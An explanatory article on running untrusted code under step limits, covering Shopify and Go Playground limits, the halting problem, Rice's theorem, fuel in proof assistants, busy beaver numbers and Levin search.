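# Running an Untrusted Program Under a Step Limit: What Is Guaranteed and What Is Not

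## What does it mean to run a program under a step limit?

A step limit is a cap on the number of elementary operations a program may carry out before another program stops it. People use step limits when they have to run code that they did not write and have not checked. Shopify, whose software runs online shops, uses one at the checkout, where small programs from outside developers work out discounts or delivery options while a customer is paying. If one of these programs went into an endless loop, the customer might never finish the purchase. According to *Function APIs*, Shopify's reference for these developers, a program may execute 11 million instructions for a cart of up to 200 line items, and proportionally more for a larger cart. Shopify stops any program that exceeds its limit and reports an error.

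The Go Playground limits programs by time rather than by steps. Anyone can type a Go program into a web page, and Go's servers compile it, run it and send back the output. The service's published source code limits each run to five seconds, and a program that exceeds the limit gets the error "timeout running program". The Go Blog's *Inside the Go Playground*, which describes an older version, explains that limiting run time makes the service more predictable and defends against denial-of-service attacks, in which somebody ties up a server so that others cannot use it.

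A step limit is more predictable than a time limit because the number of steps depends only on the program and its input. A busy server does less work in five seconds than an idle one, so under a time limit the same program might finish one day and fail the next. Shopify also bars these programs from using clocks or random numbers, so a program that goes over the step limit on a particular cart will go over it every time.

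### Programs, steps and the universal machine

A program is a finite list of instructions, and a step is the execution of one of them. What counts as one instruction depends on the machine. In *InstructionCountLimitExceededError in Product Discount Function API*, a thread on Shopify's forum, a developer called temurbek asked whether declaring a variable or a loop counts as one instruction. The reply was that the unit is an instruction of WebAssembly, a low-level format into which programmers can translate code from many languages, and that developers can't read the count directly off the source code. They have to run the program and measure it.

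The theory uses a much simpler machine, which Alan Turing described in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). The machine has a tape divided into squares, reads one square at a time, and is always in one of a finite number of conditions. A fixed table determines what it does next, based on its current condition and the symbol it reads. It may write or erase a symbol, shift one square to the left or right, and change its condition. Turing called each such change a "move", and we count each move as one step. Each move involves only a small, fixed amount of work. If a single step could go on forever, a limit on steps would not guarantee that the run ends.

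Turing's first example is a machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately and never stops. Its table of instructions has four lines. Turing then showed how to turn any such table into a single whole number, and one such number for this machine is 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317. Because a program can be written as a number, it is data like any other and can be the input to a second program.

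The most important of these second programs is the universal machine. It takes a description of any other program and that program's input, then carries out the program's steps. Turing's version does this one move at a time. It looks up the other machine's rules, works out what the tape and the condition would be after the next move, writes that down, and repeats.

A universal machine alone offers no protection, because it never stops if the program it is running never stops. But it runs the program one step at a time, so it can easily be made to count the steps. Shopify uses the same basic arrangement, though the details differ. The *untrusted program* is the one whose behaviour the person running it has not checked and does not assume to be benign. It may be hostile, or it may just have a mistake in a loop condition. The *wrapper* is the trusted program that runs the untrusted one, counts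 its steps and stops it when the count reaches the step limit. If the untrusted program has not finished by then, the wrapper returns a special answer, the *timeout result*.

For a program p, an input x and a step limit N, the wrapper W therefore computes the following:

- W(p, x, N) = the output of p on x, if p finishes within N steps;
- W(p, x, N) = TIMEOUT, if it does not.

TIMEOUT has to be an answer that p could not produce itself, or nobody could tell a program that ran out of steps from one that printed the word. W always finishes because it runs at most N steps of p. This assumes that W can be trusted to work correctly, but W is a program and can have bugs too. The Go team once had to repair the Playground's sandbox because errors in it were causing processes to run forever.

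### The halting problem

Shopify needs a counter to catch programs that never stop because it can't reliably identify and reject them when they arrive. Deciding whether a given program ever stops on a given input is the *halting problem*, and no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Strachey (1965) called this a "well-known piece of folk-lore among programmers" in *An impossible program*, a letter to a computing journal.

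The proof is short. The version here follows Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* Suppose that somebody has written a perfect checker, H. Given any program p and any input x, H always finishes, and it answers "yes" if p stops on x and "no" if p does not. Anyone who has H can use it as a component of a new program, q, which takes a program p as its input and does this:

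1. Run H to find out whether p stops when its input is p itself.
2. If the answer is "yes", go into an endless loop.
3. If the answer is "no", stop immediately.

A program can take its own text as input. For example, a program that counts words can count the words in its own source code.

Suppose q runs with itself as input. If H returns "yes, q stops on q", then q goes into its endless loop. If H returns "no, q does not stop on q", then q stops immediately. H must return one of these answers, and both are wrong, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

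The argument does not depend on how H works. A cleverer checker fails too, because it can itself be used to build a q that defeats it. The argument does not rule out a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", or one that accepts only programs of a restricted kind. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, a paper that applies computability theory to AI, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) point out that halting can still be predicted for some programs, though no method can do so for all of them. Many programs are easy to predict. For example, a program that has no loops or backward jumps and never calls itself will reach the end of its instructions and stop.

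A checker can catch some endless runs by detecting when a program returns to an earlier state, but a program can also run forever without repeating a state. Hamkins and Nenu give the example of a program that searches for ever larger pairs of twin primes (prime numbers that differ by two, such as 11 and 13) and prints a digit each time it finds one. If there were a largest pair, someone watching would see the program still testing new numbers after finding it, but the program would never print another digit.

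Turing's 1936 paper does not state the halting problem in its modern form, although textbooks usually credit it with proving the problem undecidable (that is, beyond any algorithm that always answers correctly). Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" does not appear in the paper and that Turing meant his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number. He proved that some related questions are undecidable, including whether a machine will go on printing digits indefinitely. Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential argument about stopping in a 1952 book, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. *The origins of the halting problem* (Lucas, 2021) likewise credits Kleene with essentially the modern formulation. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, because the 1936 paper contains both the universal machine and the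 idea of feeding programs to other programs.

### Rice's theorem

Like the question of whether a program stops, nearly every question about what a program computes is undecidable, as Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. In modern terms, *Rice's theorem* is that, for any non-trivial property of programs' input-output behaviour, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has that property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

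A program that checks passwords should accept exactly one input, and a buyer might want to know that its author did not leave in a second password for private use. One of the examples Alfonseca and colleagues give is that no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and determine whether it accepts exactly one input.

Rice's theorem applies only to properties of a program's input-output behaviour, a restriction people often omit when they quote it. Whether a program is longer than a hundred lines is a non-trivial property, but anybody can settle it by counting. The theorem doesn't cover it because length is a property of the program's text, and two programs that give identical answers to every input may differ in length. Rice also noted that there will be "special methods for particular functions". A reviewer who reads a particular thirty-line password checker may well be able to prove that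 it has no second password. The theorem rules out a procedure that can do this for every program.

### Asking whether a program stops and making it stop

We can guarantee that an unknown program will stop by halting it after N steps. People sometimes think the halting problem rules this out, but that problem is about predicting whether a program will stop if left alone. No general method can make that prediction, and enforcing a step limit doesn't require it.

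Ethereum is a blockchain whose participants' computers all run programs that users have submitted. Its white paper warns that a malicious user could disable the network with an infinite loop, and explains that because of the halting problem there is no general way to detect such a program. The white paper's remedy is to require every transaction to state the maximum number of computational steps it may take. This works despite the impossibility result because a step limit can stop a program without anyone having to determine whether it would halt on its own.

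With a step limit, one can also ask whether p stops on x within N steps, and anyone can answer this by running p on x for N steps. The difficulty arises only when there is no limit. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin makes the same point about time in the lecture *A Century of Controversy over the Foundations of Mathematics*, where he says that one can learn whether a program halts within a year by running it for a year.

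Replacing the impossible checker H with the wrapper W shows how limited W's guarantee is. Suppose a program r takes a program p as input and runs W(p, p, N) for a fixed step limit N. If W returns an ordinary output, r loops forever. If W returns TIMEOUT, r stops. When r runs on itself, it cannot finish within N steps, because W would then return an ordinary output and r would loop forever. So W returns TIMEOUT, and r stops some time after step N, which involves no contradiction. The TIMEOUT result was correct because r had not finished after N steps, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that r never stops.

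A timeout shows only that the program did not finish within N steps. It might never have finished, or it might have been one instruction away from the right answer. The program and wrapper together are guaranteed to stop, but the wrapper does not change the untrusted program, which may still run forever if somebody runs it without the wrapper.

### Three meanings of "safe"

Even if the wrapper works and the program is certain to stop, it may not be safe to run. In ordinary speech, "safe" can mean at least three things here, and a program can be safe in one sense and dangerous in another.

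A step limit ensures that the program ends, which is very useful to somebody running a shared server.

It can also mean that the program does nothing forbidden while it runs. A step limit does little to ensure this. A program that can reach a customer database may need only a small fraction of 11 million instructions to copy the important data, and it will then finish normally. Conversely, a program that adds one to a counter forever breaks only the rule about stopping. Computer scientists define such requirements more strictly, in terms of a program's *trace*, the sequence of actions or states it passes through in one run. A *safety property*, such as "never open a network connection", is a requirement on traces for which every violation appears after finitely many steps and cannot be undone later. A *liveness property* is a requirement that something good eventually happens, such as "every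 request eventually receives a reply". No finite part of a run can violate it, because the reply might still come. The technical meaning of "safety" is narrower than the everyday one, and a program can satisfy every safety property that somebody wrote down and still do harm that nobody anticipated.

Finally, "safe" can mean that the surroundings are in good order after the program has gone. The Playground shows that the three meanings are separate, because it uses a different mechanism for each. In the version of the sandbox code that Go (2019) published, a timer ends the wait after five seconds. The program runs inside a container, a walled-off environment, which has no network connection, so the program cannot contact other machines whatever its code. The service then discards the container, along with any changes the program made to it. Without the timer, the other two protections would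 remain, but a submitted program could run for hours.

Stopping a program partway can itself cause damage. Ethereum's white paper describes a program that holds money for its users and handles a withdrawal in two operations, first sending the user the balance and then setting the recorded balance to zero. An attacker requests a withdrawal and supplies enough steps for the payment but too few for the update. The program stops at its limit, having done nothing forbidden, since the attacker was entitled to the money. But if the payment stood, the records would still show the full balance, and the attacker could withdraw it again. Ethereum prevents this by reversing every change the program has made if it runs out of steps. The attacker still pays the fee.

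## Why does a step limit guarantee that a program stops?

The wrapper W fits in seven lines. It takes an untrusted program p, its input x and a step limit, which we now write as T (for time) instead of N:

```
W(p, x, T):
    load p and x, and set counter to T
    while counter > 0:
        simulate one step of p
        lower counter by 1
        if p has finished, return its output
    return TIMEOUT
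```

A machine that runs a program p for at most T steps is a universal machine with a counter added. Arora and Barak (2006) build one in their textbook draft, *Complexity Theory*, as a Turing machine with several tapes. One tape holds the description of p, another holds p's current state, and another holds the contents of p's working memory. The counter has its own tape and counts down from T to 0.

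W stops for every p and every x. The counter starts at a whole number T, and each pass through the loop lowers it by one. The loop ends when the counter reaches zero, so W makes at most T passes. Each pass consists of one simulated step, one subtraction and one check, each of which takes finite time.

Programmers use the same method to prove that ordinary loops end. They look for a whole number that never goes below zero and decreases on every pass. For an unfamiliar program, that number may be very hard to find, and for a program that runs forever, there isn't one. W maintains such a number itself, so the proof requires no search and doesn't depend on what p does.

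W also returns the right answer, because after k passes it has carried out exactly the first k steps of p.

The proof assumes that every simulated step finishes. A Turing machine's moves always finish, but an instruction on a real host might not, for example if it waits for data that never arrives.

The proof also assumes that p cannot write to the counter. If p could add one to the counter at every step, the counter would never fall and W would run forever. Arora and Barak's machine rules this out because p's instructions can refer only to p's own tapes, and the counter is not on any of them.

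### An example with the Collatz rule

Let p be a program that takes a positive whole number and applies a rule to it repeatedly until the number is 1. If the number is even, p halves it. If it is odd, p multiplies it by 3 and adds 1. Each application of the rule counts as one step.

Starting from 27, the numbers run 82, 41, 124, 62, 31 and so on. They climb to 9,232 at step 77 and reach 1 at step 111. With a limit of 100, the counter reaches zero when the number is 53, and W returns TIMEOUT. With a limit of 111, the counter reaches zero on the same pass that the number reaches 1, and W returns 1 because it checks whether p has finished before it checks the counter again. If those two checks were in the other order, W would return TIMEOUT even though p had finished.

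Nobody has proved that every starting number eventually reaches 1, although computers have checked all of them up to 2.36 × 10²¹. For a larger starting number, we may not know whether p ever stops, but W stops after at most T passes.

### Why this does not contradict the halting problem

W can stop p without predicting whether p would stop by itself. To make that prediction, we would have to find out whether W returns an ordinary output for some T. We could search by running W with T = 1, then T = 2, then T = 3 and so on. If p stops on x, this search will succeed. If p never stops, each run of W will still end, but the search will not, and we could never safely give up.

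Any computable rule for choosing the step limit will cut off some programs that would have finished. Suppose an algorithm b took p and x and returned a number at least as large as p's running time whenever p stops on x. Then we could run W(p, x, b(p, x)). An ordinary output would mean that p stops on x, and TIMEOUT would mean that it never does. This would solve the halting problem, so b cannot exist.

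### What the simulation costs

Simulating a step takes longer than executing it. In the simpler of Arora and Barak's two constructions, the universal machine scans its main tape to find the symbols p is reading, looks up what p does next, scans the tape again to make the changes, and lowers the counter. After T steps, p may have filled a number of squares proportional to T, so each scan can take about T moves and the whole run can take about T² moves.

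Hennie and Stearns's *Two-Tape Simulation of Multitape Turing Machines* (1966) reduced this to about T log T moves on a machine with two tapes. Simulating p efficiently is difficult because p may have several tapes, each with its own reading head, and the heads can move far apart. Hennie and Stearns keep all the symbols that p is about to read in one "home" column and shift the contents of p's tapes past it. Shifting everything at every step would again take about T² moves in total, so they divide the tape on each side of the home column into areas of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more columns, with spare room in each area for overflow. Most shifts then move only symbols in the small areas near the home column.

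A rearrangement that reaches the area of 2ⁱ columns takes a number of moves proportional to 2ⁱ, but the machine needs one only about once every 2ⁱ steps. Over the whole run, the rearrangements for each size of area therefore take a number of moves proportional to T. There are about log T sizes, so the total is proportional to T log T. For a limit of a million steps, this is about 20 million moves, where the simpler method might take a million million, with each figure multiplied by a constant. Arora and Barak note that the constant depends on how many symbols, states and tapes p has, but not on T or the length of the input.

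The counter adds very little work. Its last binary digit changes at every subtraction, the one before it at every second subtraction, the next at every fourth, and so on. A single subtraction can change all 20 digits of a counter that starts at a million, but T subtractions change only about 2T digits in total, so nearly all of W's work is in imitating p.

### How hard is the question with a limit?

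We can find out whether p stops on x within T steps by running W, but how difficult this question is depends on how we write T. This is because complexity theorists measure running time against the length of the input, which includes T. A limit of a million takes a million marks in unary and 20 digits in binary.

If T is in unary, the input is at least T symbols long, so T log T moves is a modest amount of work relative to the input's length. The question is therefore in P, the class of yes-or-no questions that some program can answer in polynomial time, meaning within a fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. It is also *P-complete*, which means that one can easily translate every other question in P into it. For example, if a machine M answers some question in at most n² steps, one can change M so that it stops when the answer is "yes" and loops when the answer is "no". The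 new machine stops within about n² steps exactly when the answer to the original question is "yes".

This matters to anyone hoping to get the result of a long run quickly by splitting the work among many processors. Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995) write in *Limits to Parallel Computation* that all P-complete problems appear to lack highly parallel solutions. If parallel processors could greatly speed up W, they could do the same for every problem in P.

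If T is written in binary, n digits can express a limit of nearly 2ⁿ, and W may have to simulate that many steps. The question is now *EXPTIME-complete*, meaning it is among the hardest that a program can answer in exponential time. Here we can prove that no polynomial-time method exists by adding a step count to the proof that the halting problem is undecidable.

No checker can decide within n² steps whether any given program of length n, run on itself, stops within 2ⁿ steps. Suppose a checker F could. We can build a program q from F just as we built one from the perfect checker H, so that q, run on itself, does the opposite of F's output. If F outputs "no", q must stop within 2ⁿ steps to contradict it. It does, because it needs little more than n² steps, which is well within 2ⁿ as long as q is not very short, and we can always lengthen q with unused instructions. F is therefore wrong about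 q, so F cannot exist. The same argument works for n³ or any other fixed power of n.

This argument does not rule out W, because W needs at least 2ⁿ steps to simulate 2ⁿ steps. A q built from W would therefore stop too late to prove W wrong.

Hennie and Stearns use a clock in the same way. They describe a machine that simulates whichever machine its input specifies while keeping time. If the simulation finishes in time, their machine gives the opposite answer; otherwise, it gives an arbitrary answer and stops. They conclude that more time allows a machine to solve more problems. For suitably regular time limits, if U(n) grows faster than T(n) log T(n), then some problem is solvable within U(n) steps but not within T(n) steps. The logarithmic factor accounts for the extra steps the simulation takes.

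### Limits that depend on the input

W can calculate T from the input before the run begins instead of using a constant, much as Shopify allows more instructions for a larger cart. The same proof works as long as this calculation always finishes, so T can be any computable function that gives a whole number for every input.

In complexity theory, it also matters that computing the limit takes no longer than the limit itself. Arora and Barak call functions with this property *time-constructible*, and their examples include n log n, n² and 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the input. Costa (2012), in *Turing Machines as Clocks, Rulers and Randomizers*, gives full constructions of clocks for some of these functions, including one that makes exactly n² moves on all but the shortest inputs. No clock can read its input and stop after exactly n moves, because the machine needs one more move to detect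 the end of the input.

Costa then runs a machine and a clock side by side. If the machine finishes first, its answer stands. If the clock runs out first, the combined machine answers "no". (This is enough for Costa's purpose, but somebody using the combined machine could not tell a real "no" from a timeout.)

We can use these clocks to list everything computable in polynomial time. Turing machines can be numbered, so we can make a table with a column for every machine and a row for each of the clocks n², n³, n⁴ and so on. Each cell holds one machine combined with one clock. We can put all the cells in a single list by going through the table diagonally.

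Every entry in the list runs in polynomial time because its clock stops it after a polynomial number of steps. Every question in P also has an entry. Some machine answers the question within a polynomial number of steps, and one of the clocks allows at least that many on all but finitely many inputs. We can write the answers for the remaining inputs directly into the machine's table of instructions. The same method lists the functions computable in polynomial time, if the combined machine returns some fixed value when the clock runs out.

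We could not have made this list by collecting programs and throwing out the slow ones, because no algorithm can tell in every case whether a program runs in polynomial time. To see why, take any p and x and write a program s that does the following on an input of length n:

1. Run W(p, x, n).
2. If the result is TIMEOUT, stop.
3. Otherwise, waste 2ⁿ steps and then stop.

If p never stops on x, then s always times out and runs in polynomial time. If p does stop, then s takes exponential time on every sufficiently long input. A general method for deciding whether s runs in polynomial time would therefore solve the halting problem. A polynomial step limit makes that decision unnecessary, because cutting off a program that is too slow produces a different program that runs in polynomial time.

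### Fuel in proof assistants

Step limits have a different use in *proof assistants*, which are programs that check mathematical proofs, such as Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean. Their logic requires every function to be total, meaning that it gives an answer for every input. If a proof assistant accepted the definition f(n) = f(n) + 1, which calls itself forever, then subtracting f(n) from both sides would give 0 = 1, and from that one could prove anything.

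Rocq therefore accepts a recursive definition only if it can verify that something gets smaller at each call. The obvious definition of the Collatz process fails this test, since nobody knows of a quantity that always shrinks. The usual remedy is to add an argument, called *fuel*, that goes down by one each time:

```
reach(t, 1)     = DONE
reach(0, n)     = TIMEOUT
reach(t + 1, n) = reach(t, next(n))
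```

Here next(n) applies the Collatz rule once, and the first matching line applies. The function is total because t decreases with every call. As before, reach(100, 27) is TIMEOUT and reach(111, 27) is DONE.

People who prove things about programming languages have the same problem with *interpreters*, which are programs that run other programs. *Mechanized semantics* (2010) explains that one cannot write a Coq function that takes any command and returns its final state, because some commands never end. If the function also takes a number n that limits the computation, it can return either the final state or a symbol for "insufficient recursion depth". The function is monotone in n, which means that increasing n can replace that symbol with a final state but never changes a final state already returned.

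The developers of CakeML, a compiler for a dialect of the programming language ML, rely on this method. They have proved in the proof assistant HOL4 that their compiler translates programs correctly. The proof requires an exact definition of what each program does, including programs that never stop. *Functional Big-step Semantics* (Owens, Myreen and colleagues, 2016) explains the approach with a small language that has C-style loops. The paper's first interpreter is ordinary code and runs forever on a loop whose condition is always true. The version in HOL4 adds a clock and an extra result, Rtimeout.

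Owens and colleagues lower the clock only when a loop is about to repeat. Everywhere else, the interpreter moves to a smaller piece of the program's text, which can't continue indefinitely. Their proof of termination therefore uses a pair of numbers, the clock and the size of that piece. At every call, either the clock falls, or it doesn't rise and the text gets shorter.

Kumar and Myreen (2018), in *Clocked Definitions in HOL*, distinguish fuel that limits the length of a run (a length clock) from fuel that limits its depth (a depth clock). When one command follows another, a depth clock gives both the full amount of fuel available before the first. Suppose a loop makes 10 passes, and each pass runs an inner loop that also makes 10. A length clock that uses one unit per pass needs 110 units, for 10 outer passes and 100 inner ones. A depth clock needs only 20, because the inner loop's passes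 do not reduce the fuel left for the outer loop. Both clocks guarantee that the interpreter stops, but only the length clock caps the total work.

A length clock has to be passed from each command to the next, which brings back the assumption that the untrusted program cannot write to the counter. HOL will not accept the definition without a proof that a command never returns a higher clock value than it received, which is awkward to prove before the function is defined. Kumar and Myreen solve this with a small function called fix_clock, which resets the clock to its earlier value if it has gone up. Once HOL has accepted the definition, they prove that the clock never goes up, and then remove fix_clock. They used this technique to tidy up the definitions of the CakeML compiler's 13 intermediate languages.

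Fuel also gives a precise definition of running forever. In Owens and colleagues' definition, a program terminates if some starting value of the clock gives an ordinary result, and it diverges (never stops) if every starting value gives Rtimeout. A single timeout doesn't show that a program diverges, and nobody can run it with every value, but it is sometimes easy to prove something about all of them. Take a loop whose condition is always true and whose body does nothing. With a clock of 0, it times out when it tries to go round again. With a clock of c + 1, it goes round once and is then the same loop with a clock of c. So if it times out with c, it also times out with c + 1, and by induction it times out with every value and therefore diverges. The CakeML developers use this definition to prove that a program that runs forever still does so after their compiler translates it.

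## How large must the limit be, and what is lost if it is too small?

The wrapper W stops for every step limit T, so the proof that it stops doesn't help in choosing T. The choice matters because W gives the output of the untrusted program p only on inputs where p finishes within T steps.

A step limit can make two equivalent programs return different results. Suppose both sort lists correctly, but on a list of 10,000 names one takes 100 million steps and the other takes 200,000. Under a limit of a million steps, only the faster one returns a sorted list. A limit can also hide a difference between programs. Under the same limit, a program that counts to a billion and then prints 7 returns TIMEOUT on every input, just as one that loops forever does.

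### No rule spares every program that stops

As we have seen, a computable rule that always set T high enough would solve the halting problem. For any particular rule, we can also build a program that the rule cuts off too early. Let b be a rule that always finishes and returns a limit b(p, x) for running p on x. Now write a program q that takes a program p as its input and does this:

1. Compute b(p, p).
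2. Count down from that number to zero.
3. Stop.

Because b always finishes, q stops on every input. When q runs on itself, it computes b(q, q) and then takes at least that many further steps to count down. The whole run is longer than b(q, q) steps, so a wrapper that uses b's limit returns TIMEOUT for a run that would have finished.

If we multiply b's limits by a billion or add an exception for q, we get a new rule, and the same construction produces a program that defeats it.

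For any finite set of programs and inputs, a step limit equal to the length of the longest run that stops is large enough for all such runs to finish, but that length is hard to find.

### Busy beaver numbers

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó turned this problem into a game. It uses all the Turing machines that have n states (Turing's "conditions") and only the symbols 0 and 1, each started on a tape filled with 0s. Some of them will run forever. The *busy beaver number* S(n) is the number of steps in the longest run that stops, so it is also the smallest limit that lets every machine that would eventually stop do so. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof, completed in 2024, that the fifth is 47,176,870.

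The machine that sets the five-state record has only nine instructions:

| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, go right, change to B | write 1, go left, change to C |
| B | write 1, go right, change to C | write 1, go right, stay in B |
| C | write 1, go right, change to D | write 0, go left, change to E |
| D | write 1, go left, change to A | write 1, go left, stay in D |
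| E | stop | write 0, go left, change to A |

One two-symbol machine with five states, started in state A on a blank tape, stops on step 47,176,870, when it first reads a 0 in state E. A limit of 47,176,869 would cut it off one step early. A limit of 47,176,870 settles the halting problem for every two-symbol, five-state machine that starts on a blank tape, because any that is still running after that many steps will never stop. For these machines, a TIMEOUT at that limit proves that the machine runs forever.

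Earlier runs were a poor guide to how large this limit had to be. In 1983, the longest known run of a five-state machine that halts took 134,467 steps. A limit a hundred times higher would still have cut off the record machine, which Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found in 1989. It took another 35 years to prove that no five-state machine runs longer and then halts, because somebody had to show that every machine still running after that many steps would run forever.

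There are about 16.7 trillion possible five-state tables. Blanchard and colleagues' method starts with an empty table and chooses an instruction only when the machine needs it, which leaves 181,385,789 machines to examine. Programs called deciders settled almost all of these. Most deciders try to show that a machine never stops by finding a set of situations that includes its starting point, has no way out, and contains none in which it stops. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs, including one that falls into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. Coq checked the whole proof, and BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, *TMBR* (2026), reports that contributors finished translating it into Lean in July 2026 with help from the AI model Claude. People learned the right limit only by working out whether each machine stops, which is the question the limit was meant to answer.

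A sixth state adds only two entries to the table, but no computer could count to the limit that six-state machines need. The best lower bound, which a contributor known as mxdys found in June 2025, was still the record in November 2026. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives it as

S(6) > 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.

The double arrow stands for a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. You can reach the bound by building three towers of tens. The first has eight tens, and each of the other two has as many tens as the value of the tower before it. The record in 2022 was a tower of about 15 tens. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that mxdys broke it twice within nine days.

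Nobody has run the new record machine to the end, but we know that it stops because mxdys worked out what it does. Shawn Ligocki explains in a comment on Aaronson's blog post *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that the machine repeatedly applies a fast-growing function to a number and stops when the result leaves a particular remainder. Any step limit that a real computer could reach would cut the machine off before it stopped.

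For other six-state machines, nobody knows whether a run that timed out would eventually finish. On 30 October 2026, mxdys's list had 1,303 undecided machines, or 608 if equivalent ones count once. BusyBeaverWiki's contributors have run each undecided machine for at least ten trillion steps. One of them, Antihydra, in effect applies a rule much like the Collatz rule. It starts with 8, multiplies even numbers by 3/2, and replaces an odd number x with (3x − 1)/2, giving 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. Antihydra stops only if the odd numbers so far ever come to more than twice the number of even ones. Blanchard and colleagues put the chance of that at less than 1 in 10 to the power of 224 million, but nobody has proved that it won't happen. They predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6), deliberately echoing Allen Brady's 1990 prediction about S(5).

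A smallest sufficient limit, S(n), exists for every n, but for large enough n its value cannot be proved from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Aaronson describes a 643-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC and stops if it finds one. If ZFC could prove the value of S(643), it could also prove that this machine runs for more than S(643) steps and therefore forever. That would be a proof in ZFC of its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if ZFC is consistent.

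### Languages in which every program stops

We could avoid choosing a limit by using a language in which every program stops, such as the language of functions that Rocq accepts. But such a language L can't normally express its own interpreter, the program interp(p, x) that returns the output of any L program p on input x.

The proof needs L to have some very ordinary abilities. Its programs must be able to take the text of a program as input, use an input twice, call another program and add one to a number. If interp were an L program, we could then write another:

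d(p) = interp(p, p) + 1

Since every L program stops, running d on itself must output a number, d(d). By the definition of d, d(d) = interp(d, d) + 1. But interp(d, d) is the output of d on d, so d(d) = d(d) + 1, which is impossible. In an ordinary language there is no contradiction, because d(d) never stops. It calls interp(d, d), which starts d(d) again, and so on. *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* derives the undecidability of the halting problem from the same general scheme.

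The conditions on L matter. *The Solver's Paradox for SAT* (2025) cites an exception, the self-interpreter for F-omega in Brown and Palsberg's *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier* (2016). Every program in F-omega stops, but its type system, which restricts what each program may take as input, excludes the program d.

Where the conditions do hold, choosing a limit is difficult inside L as well. L can usually express the wrapper W for its own programs, since W always stops. If L could also express a function b that gave a large enough limit for every program p and input x, then W(p, x, b(p, x)) would be an interpreter for L written in L, which the conditions rule out. So L can run any of its programs under a given limit, but no function in L computes a large enough limit for all of them.

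The interpreter for L always stops and can be written in an ordinary language, but not in L, so L leaves out at least one useful program that is guaranteed to finish. The list of polynomial-time programs in the previous section has the same gap. A program that takes a position in the list and an input, and runs the entry at that position on that input, always stops. But it can't run in polynomial time, because the clocks in the list include every power of n.

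### Doubling the limit and taking turns

If we don't know how many steps p needs, we can run it with a limit of 1, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, starting again after each timeout. The Collatz program needs 111 steps to get from 27 to 1. The runs with limits from 1 to 64 use 127 steps, and the program then finishes under a limit of 128, for a total of 238. Raising the limit by one each time would have taken 6,216 steps. In general, if p needs t steps, doubling takes fewer than 4t, not counting the wrapper's overhead. If the host can save p's state, pausing p at each limit and then resuming it takes even fewer steps.

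As with the search in the previous section, the series of attempts ends only if p stops. To guarantee that it ends, we would have to cap the total number of steps, and again have to choose the cap.

If several programs might solve a problem, we can alternate between them. For example, depth-first search follows one path as far as it goes before trying another, while breadth-first search explores all paths together. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* warns that picking the wrong one can slow a search by a factor of 10,000 or more. Alternating between the two takes at most about twice as long as running the better one alone. It also stops if either of them does, whereas running one to completion first could leave us waiting forever.

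Even an infinite list of programs can take turns. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a schedule called SIMPLE, which gives every second step to program 1, every second remaining step to program 2, and so on:

1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 5, …

Program k gets one step in every 2ᵏ. If it needs t steps to find and check an answer, SIMPLE takes at most 2ᵏt + 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps. A program that never stops uses only its own share of the steps and can't block the others, so the search ends if any program on the list produces a correct answer.

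### Levin's universal search

In 1973, Leonid Levin published a more efficient way to share out the time. His method, *Levin search*, is for problems whose answers are quick to check. For example, it may be hard to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051, but anyone can check 83 and 97 with one multiplication. The search runs all possible programs and must check whatever they output, because most of the programs have nothing to do with the problem and may print anything.

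A program l bits long gets a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the time, so a 3-bit program gets an eighth. These fractions add up to at most 1 if no program's code is the beginning of another's. One version works in phases. In phase i, it runs each program shorter than i bits for 2ⁱ⁻ˡ steps, so each program's limit doubles every phase. In phase 10, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 9-bit program gets 2.

If some program of length l finds an answer and checks it in t steps, Levin search takes about 2ˡ × t steps. The factor 2ˡ doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so as problems grow, Levin search slows down at the same rate as the best program for solving them. But if the best program is 100 bits long, the factor is about 10³⁰. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (2022), Levin acknowledges that this idea of an optimal search ignores constant factors "completely".

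Levin search always stops if an answer exists, because one of the programs it tries prints that answer. If there is no answer, the search runs forever.

Hutter shows how to replace the factor 2ˡ with 5 when we already have a correct program that may be slow. The method spends 10% of its time searching through proofs for programs that provably give the same outputs, together with limits on their running times. It spends another 10% calculating those limits for the given input, and the remaining 80% running whichever program has the lowest limit so far, for 1, 2, 4, 8 and more steps. The answer doesn't need checking, since only provably correct programs run. The method stops whenever the original program would. However, the fixed start-up time grows exponentially with the length of the proof, so a proof of 1,000 bits could add more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps.

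### Restarting randomised programs

Running a program again with the same limit is pointless if it will take the same steps, but a program that makes random choices may finish within the limit on another run. Ashur and Har-Peled (2025), in *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe*, describe a program that has a 1% chance of finishing after one second and otherwise runs forever. If we stop it after one second and restart it each time, it takes 100 seconds on average to finish.

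If we know how a program's running time varies, it is best to use the same cutoff for every attempt. We learn nothing new from a failed run, so the best cutoff for the first attempt is also best for the next. If a run has probability P of finishing within t seconds, the average total time is the average length of a successful run plus t × (1 − P)/P for the failures. The best cutoff is the t that minimizes this total.

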